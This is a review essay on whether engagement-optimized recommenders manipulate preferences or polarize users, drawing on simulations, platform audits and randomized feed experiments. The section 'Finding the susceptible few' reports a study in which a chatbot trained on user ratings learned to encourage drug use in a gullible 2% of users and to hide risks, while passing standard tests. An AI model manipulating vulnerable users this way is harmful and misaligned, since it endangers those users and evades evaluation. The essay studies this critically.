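People's preferences would change somewhat even without a recommender. To approximate this "natural" shift, Carroll and colleagues simulated users who received random recommendations. They then scored each system's recommendations by three sets of preferences: those the system had induced, those users had at the start, and those users would have developed naturally. The figures below are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

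| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced by the system | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system scores highest on engagement, shown in the top row, but the same recommendations score slightly below zero when judged by the users' initial preferences. The system had led users to enjoy things they would have been indifferent to at the start, and a company that tracked only engagement would have counted this as a success.

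The myopic system pushed users toward the same region, though less strongly, and it scored only about a third as high by their initial preferences as by the induced ones. This matters for the weak version of Russell's argument because, if what people see changes what they like, even a system that optimizes only for the next choice will change it.

The last column shows a long-horizon system that Carroll and colleagues also rewarded for recommendations that suited users' initial and natural preferences. Its engagement is 30% lower than the unpenalized long-horizon system's, a drop they describe as slight. It is only about 8% lower than the ordinary myopic system's, which a platform might find easier to accept.

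Neither baseline satisfactorily defines what is good for people. A user who learns to love opera will score badly by her initial preferences, and a random feed isn't the same as life without a feed. Carroll and colleagues recognize this and treat the baselines as a cautious way to flag shifts for a closer look, accepting that some of these will be harmless.

The method could in principle run on a real platform's records, because it needs only what users saw and what they chose. When the team estimated preferences from such data, the long-horizon system scored 1.28 by initial preferences, instead of the true −0.08. The estimate understated the damage but still ranked the systems correctly. With real users, there would be no true score to check the estimate against. The team also says it chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that the degree of manipulative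 influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Polarization without a strategy

Some recent models do without long-horizon optimization altogether. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, who regard reinforcement learning for recommenders as still largely experimental, give a very simple one. A user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation *r* pulls it a little way toward itself:

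*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *α*)*x*ₜ + *αr*ₜ

At each step, the recommender only matches each person's current leaning, showing content with *r* = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content with *r* = 0 to everyone else. If *α* = 0.1, two people who almost agree, at 0.51 and 0.49, move to about 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty recommendations.

The result depends heavily on the recommender having only extreme content to offer. If it could match each opinion exactly, *r* would equal *x* and nobody's opinion would change. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest mixing in some random content. If one recommendation in five is random, the average recommendation for someone on the upper side is 0.9, so her opinion hovers around that value instead of approaching 1. They also assume that people engage with content they agree with, but acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends them.

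This remedy would backfire in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where content from the other side polarizes people. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, agreeable content polarizes them. Each assumption has some support, and more simulations won't settle which is closer to the truth.

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) added a social network in *Segregation Before Polarization*. In their model, 500 users hold opinions between −1 and 1, ignore any post more than 0.45 away from their own view, and move toward the average of the rest. Occasionally, users unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post instead. When the recommender favored posts with similar opinions, the network tended to split into like-minded groups first, and opinions diverged later but more sharply. When it favored accounts with shared contacts, opinions usually diverged before the network split.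 Neither recommender maximizes engagement. Users move apart because Zhao and colleagues assumed that they disregard distant opinions and can unfollow whoever holds them. They cite earlier models suggesting that such networks can fragment even if users see random posts.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a model in which opinions don't change and tested it on people. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about a single news event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it. Those with extreme views said yes about half the time, and the others 30 to 40% of the time.

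In a second experiment, 1,534 participants saw article lists reordered by earlier participants' choices. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everybody. The other gave the left, the center and the right separate lists, and counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks. Under the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15 to 20% less often. Clicks by participants in the center did not change significantly. The team's simulation had predicted this pattern, with a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and actual proportions of clicks.

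This is the most persuasive of these models for the weak version, because the behavior came from real people. Committed people react more, their reactions push articles up the list, and less committed people then click on what they find there. None of this requires anyone's opinion to change. But D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, not what they came to believe. Their participants were also paid to choose exactly one article from a list, which isn't much like scrolling through a feed. The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so only the simulations can separate their effects, and in those, personalization accounts for more of the effect.

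### Finding the susceptible few

All these simulations describe broad shifts, but a system could also harm a small minority and leave most people unaffected. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with chatbots instead of recommenders in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama 3, an open language model that Meta had trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

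In one setting, users told a chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might tell a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by cues in the users' backgrounds, and the result held even when those cues did not indicate that a user was gullible.

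The chatbot hardly needed to look ahead, since conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior, which they attribute to unstable training. In the therapy setting, the chatbot found users who already rewarded bad advice and did not have to change them, so this is selection, though very precise. In a setting closer to tampering, users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, asked for advice, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The simulated users who went ahead had a good time and gave the chatbot better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

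Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%. Effects on a small group are also hard to detect in studies of feeds. If a feed shifts 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.02 SD, which most readers would dismiss.

### How malleable users would have to be

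These works prove that an incentive to change users can exist, and that standard methods can learn to act on it when users are malleable enough. They do not measure how malleable real users are. In the ten-post example, extreme content starts with a click probability of 0.4, against 0.5 for mild content. For the extreme series to get more clicks over ten posts, its later click probability has to rise above about 0.54. Over a hundred posts, it has to rise above only 0.503. However long the series, the probability has to end up above 0.5, because otherwise showing only mild posts would get more clicks. If a series of posts can raise a real person's click probability by only one or two percentage points, tampering gains clicks only when the starting probabilities for the two kinds of content differ by less than that.

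That might still happen often, because a feed chooses among thousands of posts and many of them must be nearly tied. Each gain would be small, but companies care about small gains, as TikTok's launch figures show. Freitas-Groff's worry about noise still applies, especially because the gain appears many posts after the choice that produced it.

If extreme content gets more engagement than other content from the start, short-term training will select it anyway, as reallyeli argued on the forum. The strong and weak versions of Russell's argument therefore predict different feeds only where extreme content starts with somewhat less engagement and later overtakes. How often that happens depends on how quickly people's tastes change, and researchers set that speed themselves in the simulations of user tampering and preference shift.

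## Audits: what recommenders put in front of people

An audit records what a deployed system shows to real users or to automated test accounts. It doesn't need an invented rule for how people change, because it measures the feed, not people's opinions. Both versions of Russell's argument assume that real feeds show people more extreme or hostile material than they would otherwise see. Audits can test this assumption, though it is hard to work out what people would otherwise see.

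### Three ways to audit a feed

Some researchers write programs that behave like users. Each program opens the platform, watches or clicks by a fixed rule and saves the recommendations. Because the researchers control everything the account does, they can find out how its behavior changes the recommendations, but not how many real people get such recommendations or click on them.

Other researchers track real users through browser extensions or market-research panels. The records show how many people watch extreme videos and which page each person came from. Ordinary browsing records leave out recommendations people ignored, although an extension can save those too.

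Researchers can also collect an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed for the same user at the same time. The user and the followed accounts are the same in both, so any difference comes from the algorithm. This method suits Twitter, which offered both feeds, but YouTube has no equally natural baseline for its suggested videos.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains why test accounts and panels can each mislead. Suppose a far-right viewer chooses ten far-right videos out of every twenty, but would get six if he clicked on whatever YouTube suggested. A test account would record the six, which looks like evidence that YouTube promotes the far right. A panel would record the ten, but not how much YouTube contributed to them. Both numbers are needed to show that the suggestions were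 milder than the viewer's own choices.

### Does YouTube lead people to the far right?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. She wrote that its recommender "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" (quoted in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*). YouTube credits recommendations with 70% of the time users spend watching.

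In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence that users move from milder to more extreme channels. They sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The "Alt-lite" channels showed some sympathy for such ideas but disowned white supremacy. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. The team added 68 ordinary media channels for comparison. Outsiders can't see who watches a video, so the team used 72 million comments to trace users' movements between channels.

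Among people the team could track who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017, about 12% commented on at least one Alt-right video the next year. For people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was under 5%. Most of the milder groups' commenters did not make this move, but those who did were a large share of Alt-right commenters. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups' videos.

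This is good evidence that people moved but much weaker evidence about why, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. One possible explanation, based on their own data, is the supply of videos. By 2016 the Alt-lite channels had published nearly 40% of their videos, and the Alt-right channels only a little over 20%. Someone who already held far-right views in 2014 would have found more to watch on the milder Alt-lite channels, and could have moved once the Alt-right channels had published more.

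The team also collected over two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicks on them at random. When the simulated user started from an Alt-lite channel and followed the recommendations on channel pages, it came across an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time. When it followed the recommendations shown beside videos instead, the rate was about 0.05%. That figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations pointed to channels outside the sample, which the simulated user was not allowed to follow.

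Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic extremism* (2020) is usually cited on the other side. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), they found that the algorithm tended to favor mainstream media over radical or fringe channels. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, objected that their result, which covers nearly 800 political channels, holds only for new YouTube users with no viewing history. That is a serious limit, but it also applies to Horta Ribeiro's team, which collected its recommendations without logging in. Neither audit could show what YouTube recommends to somebody who has watched far-right videos for a year. The two audits also partly agree, since Horta Ribeiro's team hardly ever found Alt-right videos among the video recommendations.

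### The audience that was already there

Munger and Phillips (2022) proposed a supply-and-demand explanation in *Right-Wing YouTube*. They argue that unemployment, loneliness and distrust of institutions had made some people receptive to the far right before there were far-right videos for them to watch, and that YouTube made it cheap to produce videos for this audience. One person with a laptop can produce an hour of video in an hour, and fans can pay directly through donations. Peterson made more than $33,000 a month on the crowdfunding site Patreon before he left the site.

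They contrast this with what they call the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which the algorithm infects otherwise moderate people. In their account, the audience already existed and switched once it could find something closer to its views. Horta Ribeiro (2019), responding to an early version of the paper, agreed that they had touched on a key issue.

Munger and Phillips's main evidence is that views of far-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such material. If the algorithm were steadily turning moderates into extremists, we would expect the audience to keep growing. But view counts don't identify viewers, so new recruits could still have been replacing people who had lost interest, even as total views fell.

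Under this theory, the recommender may still be partly responsible, because recommendations affect which videos creators make. A small channel can use titles and tags to get its videos suggested alongside those of much bigger channels, and Munger and Phillips expect the combination of recommendations and profit to increase the number of niche political broadcasters. A recommender could therefore make extreme videos worth producing without persuading any viewers. Test accounts and panels can't detect this effect, because they only cover videos that creators have already decided to make.

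### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used actual viewing records from the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The number of people whose news diet was mainly far-right fell slightly after a peak in late 2016, so a slightly smaller group was watching more. In an average month over the four years, about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content.

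"Anti-woke" channels, a category that includes most of the Intellectual Dark Web, grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02% of viewing time. The team found no clear evidence that these channels were a gateway to the far right. Viewers did not drift toward more extreme videos within a single sitting. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube also read far-right sites elsewhere. These findings fit Munger and Phillips's account better than Tufekci's, but single sittings are a limited test because a change of political outlook would presumably take months.

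Chen and colleagues also saved the recommendations, which these records lack. They surveyed 1,181 Americans who had agreed to install a browser extension, which ran for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. They used lists from other researchers and from groups that monitor extremism to label some channels "extremist" and others "alternative", a milder category that includes Joe Rogan. Of the participants, 15% watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video.

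A few people did most of this viewing. About 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, and 1.7% for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels and 93% of views of alternative ones. Hostile sexism, measured in a 2018 survey, was the best predictor of viewing. The team's model predicts that a person with the lowest score would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week, and a person with the highest would watch 383.

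The team also gave "rabbit hole" a definition, which the debate had lacked. A participant had to meet four conditions, applied one after another:

| Condition | Share of participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
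| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist video. These percentages are small, but YouTube is so large that 3% of its users is still a lot of people.

The last two conditions deserve some suspicion. They exclude subscribers because subscribers have chosen the channel, but they may have discovered it through a recommendation. Someone who fell down a rabbit hole in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as already having a taste for such videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on a mock YouTube, makes the same point about first exposure. The 2018 survey doesn't settle whether recommendations had an earlier effect, because the heaviest viewers could have become resentful before then. Chen and colleagues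 themselves suggest that susceptible people may already have been radicalized, and they call their figures a lower bound.

External links also matter less than the paper's title implies. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, but so did 42% of the views of mainstream media videos.

### Comparing a viewer with his double

Unlike Ledwich and Zaitsev's audit, other audits have given test accounts a political history. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained accounts to look like people of different leanings and then always played the "up next" video. Only the very right-wing accounts got more and more far-right recommendations that matched their leaning as they went on. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*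 describes a test of YouTube, Reddit and Gab that also took account of personalization, and reports that only YouTube promoted extreme material.

*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, found seven studies of extremist content and concluded that six implicated the recommender in creating pathways to it. In one, Schmitt and colleagues could reach extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. Such results show that a path exists, but not how many people take it or whether those people would have reached extremist videos anyway.

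Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to answer that with a bot that copied a real person and three doubles that stopped copying halfway. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately choosing many that were heavy in far-right videos. For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them.
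2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed rules for 60 videos. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results. Haroon's team may still be right that very right-wing accounts get far-right recommendations, but the real people with such histories chose even more partisan videos than YouTube offered them.

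In a second experiment, bots watched videos from a far-right person's history and then from a moderate's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. This is some evidence against the strong version of Russell's argument. A system that had learned to influence people over a long series of videos would probably not stop recommending far-right videos so quickly, unless it had also learned that such viewers were unlikely to be swayed.

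However, the comparison takes the real person's habits as given. Hosseinmardi's team calls the gap between the two bots the user's "preference", but YouTube presumably suggested some of the videos in the real history, and earlier suggestions may have helped to form the user's taste. The experiment therefore tests whether YouTube pushes people who already have these habits further than they would go by themselves. In early 2023 it did not, on average. The experiment does not show how those people came to want far-right videos, which is the question that matters for preference shift.

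### The 2019 change

YouTube said its 2019 changes cut watch time on recommended "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% overall and by 70% for recommendations from channels people did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against behavioral data. If the figures are even roughly right, critics in 2018 and researchers in 2020 were describing different systems.

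| Study | Period of the data | Recommendations? | Real people's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments to 2018, recommendations from May to July 2019 | Yes, not personalized | Comments only |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021 and 2022, bots run in early 2023 | Yes | Yes |

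None of these studies recorded what YouTube recommended before January 2019, and it is too late to do so now. The browsing records cover the earlier years and show no drift toward extremes within a sitting. They are the best available evidence against the original claim, but they contain only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended. The evidence suggests that YouTube was not leading many people to the far right after 2019, and nobody has shown that it was doing so before.

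YouTube's change is interesting to people who worry about narrow optimizers. If the company's figures are accurate, it had been getting a good deal of viewing from material it later decided not to recommend, and it could greatly reduce that viewing by changing the ranking.

The evidence on newer short-video feeds is thinner. *Normalizing toxicity* set up accounts for four invented types of user and tracked their "For You" pages. Within five days, the share of misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56%, with the sharpest increases for the types built around loneliness and radicalism. After that, two of the four types began to get milder material. The rise was strikingly fast, but the study, like the early YouTube audits, is weakened by having no record of what real people with the same interests would have looked for.

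The Insider reports that 78% of political recommendations on TikTok in Germany featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing what share of the political videos on TikTok were linked to the AfD. If that share was 78%, a feed that picked political videos at random would give about the same result.

### Amplification on Twitter

Twitter's chronological feed provides such a baseline. Huszár and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used it to measure how much the ranking algorithm amplified tweets by politicians in seven countries. For each party, they compared the number of users its tweets reached on ranked timelines with the number on chronological ones. An amplification of 0% means the two numbers are equal, and 50% means the tweets reached 50% more users on ranked timelines. They also calculated amplification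 for each politician, because a party's total can hide large differences among its members.

*Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* reports that Republican members of the US Congress got more amplification than Democratic ones. This is evidence of partisan advantage, but not necessarily of a preference for extremism or hostility, because an algorithm could favor one party for writing either angrier tweets or more entertaining ones.

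Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, looked at individual users' feeds. For 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified tweets by about 22% when they came from far-left accounts the participants followed. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%. The apparent reduction in tweets from right-leaning accounts, about 11%, was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

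These comparisons can't show whether users wanted the result. Someone has to ask them to find that out. A person may follow an account for its football news but enjoy its political rants even more, in which case an algorithm that shows her the rants may be serving her well.

### Asking users what they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) asked Twitter users about the tweets the algorithm chose for them. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in 2025. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American users, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen the algorithm's feed first. The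 team had registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so it couldn't choose the outcomes that looked worst for Twitter.

The figures below show how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
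| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

GPT-4 gave broadly similar results when the team asked it to judge the tweets' emotions and politics. The team had hypothesized that the algorithm would leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants people to come back, but readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about.

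The last two rows are the most direct evidence for the third premise, that the objective departs from what people want. Twitter's code, published soon after the study, shows that the system ranked tweets by predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues cite company tests in which the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on Twitter than the chronological feed did. The algorithm therefore succeeded on the company's measure, but it selected political tweets that the same users said they wanted less. The study relied on each user's judgment of each tweet, whereas other audits rely on researchers' judgments of what is harmful.

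The departure is modest and limited to politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Critics can fairly say that engagement ranking serves people badly on political news, but not in general.

The study's comparison of the chronological and algorithmic feeds may understate what the algorithm has done to Twitter over the years. The algorithm influences whom people follow, and users learn to write the kind of tweet it promotes. Both effects make the chronological feed more like the algorithmic one. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The work comes from people with an interest in the question. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, paid for it, and two of the team had worked with him on the simulation of preference shifts.

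### Would ranking by stated preference be better?

Milli's team then built a third feed by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that participant had rated, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side. The new feed had less hostility toward the reader's own party but about as much toward the opposing one, apparently because people don't mind hostile tweets aimed at somebody else. Readers' feelings about their opponents were not significantly better than with the engagement feed.

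The team got a better result by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side. But this adds the researchers' own judgment about what is good for people, which the users had not asked for. The experiment also had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of them. A platform could search for civil tweets by political opponents, which were perhaps too rare in this small pool to make a difference.

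So stated preference is also a contestable standard. Surveys ask people to reflect, and people may give the answer they think reflects well on them. Someone may say she doesn't want to see a distressing report about a war but later be glad she read it. Clicks, by contrast, record impulses that people may regret. Milli and colleagues mention work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli's team found the reverse for political groups. Favoring one's own party may be a considered preference rather than an impulse, and a system that followed it could leave people more satisfied but no less divided.

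### From exposure to belief

All these audits measure exposure, not changes in belief. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treated watching more Alt-right videos as a sign of radicalization. To check that commenters were sympathetic, they read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. This shows that the commenters agreed with what they watched, but people who held those views before watching would have left the same comments.

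Milli's participants reported feeling worse about their political opponents immediately after reading each tweet, but the team says these feelings may not last.

Chen and colleagues come closest to tracking beliefs, because they measured racial resentment and hostile sexism in 2018 and again in 2020. Scores from the two years correlated at 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, so the most resentful people in the first survey were mostly still the most resentful two years later. This is the expected result if attitudes drive viewing. But a correlation measures only whether people keep their relative positions, so it would be the same if everyone had become equally more resentful. The correlations are also weak evidence about the heaviest viewers, because the 0.6% of participants who did most of the extremist viewing were only about seven people.

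## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

Randomized experiments can distinguish a feed that changes people's views from one that reaches people who already hold them, which audits can't do. If chance decides who gets a ranked feed and who gets a chronological one, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in their opinions comes from the feed. Researchers who ran such experiments found no effect on political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram, but did find one on X.

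### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the Facebook and Instagram experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and could change people's feeds directly. In August 2020 Meta placed invitations at the top of American adults' feeds, and more than 20,000 people on each platform took part. From September 24 to December 23, which included the presidential election, some participants kept the usual ranked feed and a randomly chosen group got the newest posts first. The researchers surveyed both groups and recorded their activity on the platforms.

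Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people who got the chronological feed spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, commented and reshared less. Some went to competitors instead, and time on TikTok rose by 36% and on YouTube by 20%. This supports the second premise, at least in the sense that ranking holds people's attention very well.

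Switching off Facebook's ranking algorithm also changed what users saw. In the ranked feed, 53.7% of posts came from politically like-minded sources and 20.7% from opposing ones, compared with 48.1% and 18.7% in the chronological feed. The chronological feed had a little over half as much uncivil content, but over two thirds more content from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy.

The team had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective polarization and disagreement on issues. It found no significant change in either, or in political knowledge or turnout. Two companion experiments, on reshared posts and like-minded sources, also detected no change in polarization.

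In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andy Guess gave some reasons for caution. Three months is long for an experiment but short next to the decade or more that some participants had already spent on Facebook. Political news made up only about 6% of the average feed, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and colleagues. According to Fortune (2023), David Lazer, another member of the project, thought that people were already looking for posts they agreed with and that ranking just made these easier to find. The null result is compatible with Lazer's explanation, but also with the ranked feed having changed people before the experiment began.

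### The emergency measures

Meta changed its ranked feed during those three months by introducing 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures had changed the comparison group's feed and that Guess's team had not reported them.

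Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess's team had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so Bagchi's team argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of that gap.

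A rough calculation suggests how large a part the measures played. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have contained 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them. That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but by 22% rather than 41%. The correction could be smaller, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began almost six weeks into the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden some of the drop. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

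Outsiders know the details of only a few of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts according to the probability, estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, until Meta withdrew it on November 30. Others demoted low-quality news publishers.

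Guess's team stood by its results and replied that it had presented them more cautiously than Meta had. The team had acknowledged in its paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

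The dispute matters more for the findings on content than for those on attitudes. A later paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes. A smaller difference in exposure to the same material is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But some of the measures also demoted hateful posts, so the chronological feed experiment used an unusually restrained ranked feed for comparison, and so it doesn't show how Facebook's ordinary ranking affected people's hostility in a quieter year.

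### X in 2023

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without the platform's help. X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to a tab, and surveyed them before and after. The experiment ran between July and September 2023, and the 4,965 people who finished it took part for an average of seven weeks.

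Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The team could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the effects of switching the algorithm on. For the attitude measures, positive numbers mean a move toward conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

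| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
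| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively.

The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the team warns that its sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other side changed measurably in either direction. The Facebook and X experiments both found no detectable effect on affective polarization, and no detectable effect on political attitudes from switching the algorithm off, but only the X team tested switching it on.

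This experiment is much better evidence for the fourth premise than any audit, because a ranking system in everyday use changed what real people thought. It doesn't specifically support the strong version of Russell's argument, since nothing in it indicates that the system chose posts *because* they would change people and make them more engaged later.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

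Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow:

1. The algorithm shows a user posts by political activists whom she doesn't follow.
2. She likes some of them and starts following their accounts.
3. Their posts now appear in her chronological feed too.
4. When she switches the algorithm off, she still sees them.

People who had used the algorithm for years would already have gone through the first two steps, so switching it off would leave many of the same accounts in their feeds.

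To check the first step, the team used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged almost five times as many likes as posts in the other feed. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher there (about 20%), and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher (about 3%). Posts by news organizations were 58% less common, and posts by political activists were 27% more common.

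For the second step, 2,387 participants let the team see which accounts they followed. Those who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. Their chronological feeds also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the mix of accounts people followed.

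The attitude levels also fit this explanation. After seven weeks, 25% of people who had switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23% of those who had been on it all along and 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who switched ended up close to the long-term users, as we would expect if the algorithm has most of its effect in the early weeks and the effect then lasts.

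This is a small real-world case of the loop in the simulations, where a recommendation changes the user's state and her new state changes what she sees next. The user takes part by deciding whether to follow the activist. Somebody could reasonably say that she found a writer she likes, much as Freitas-Groff said about discovering a new channel.

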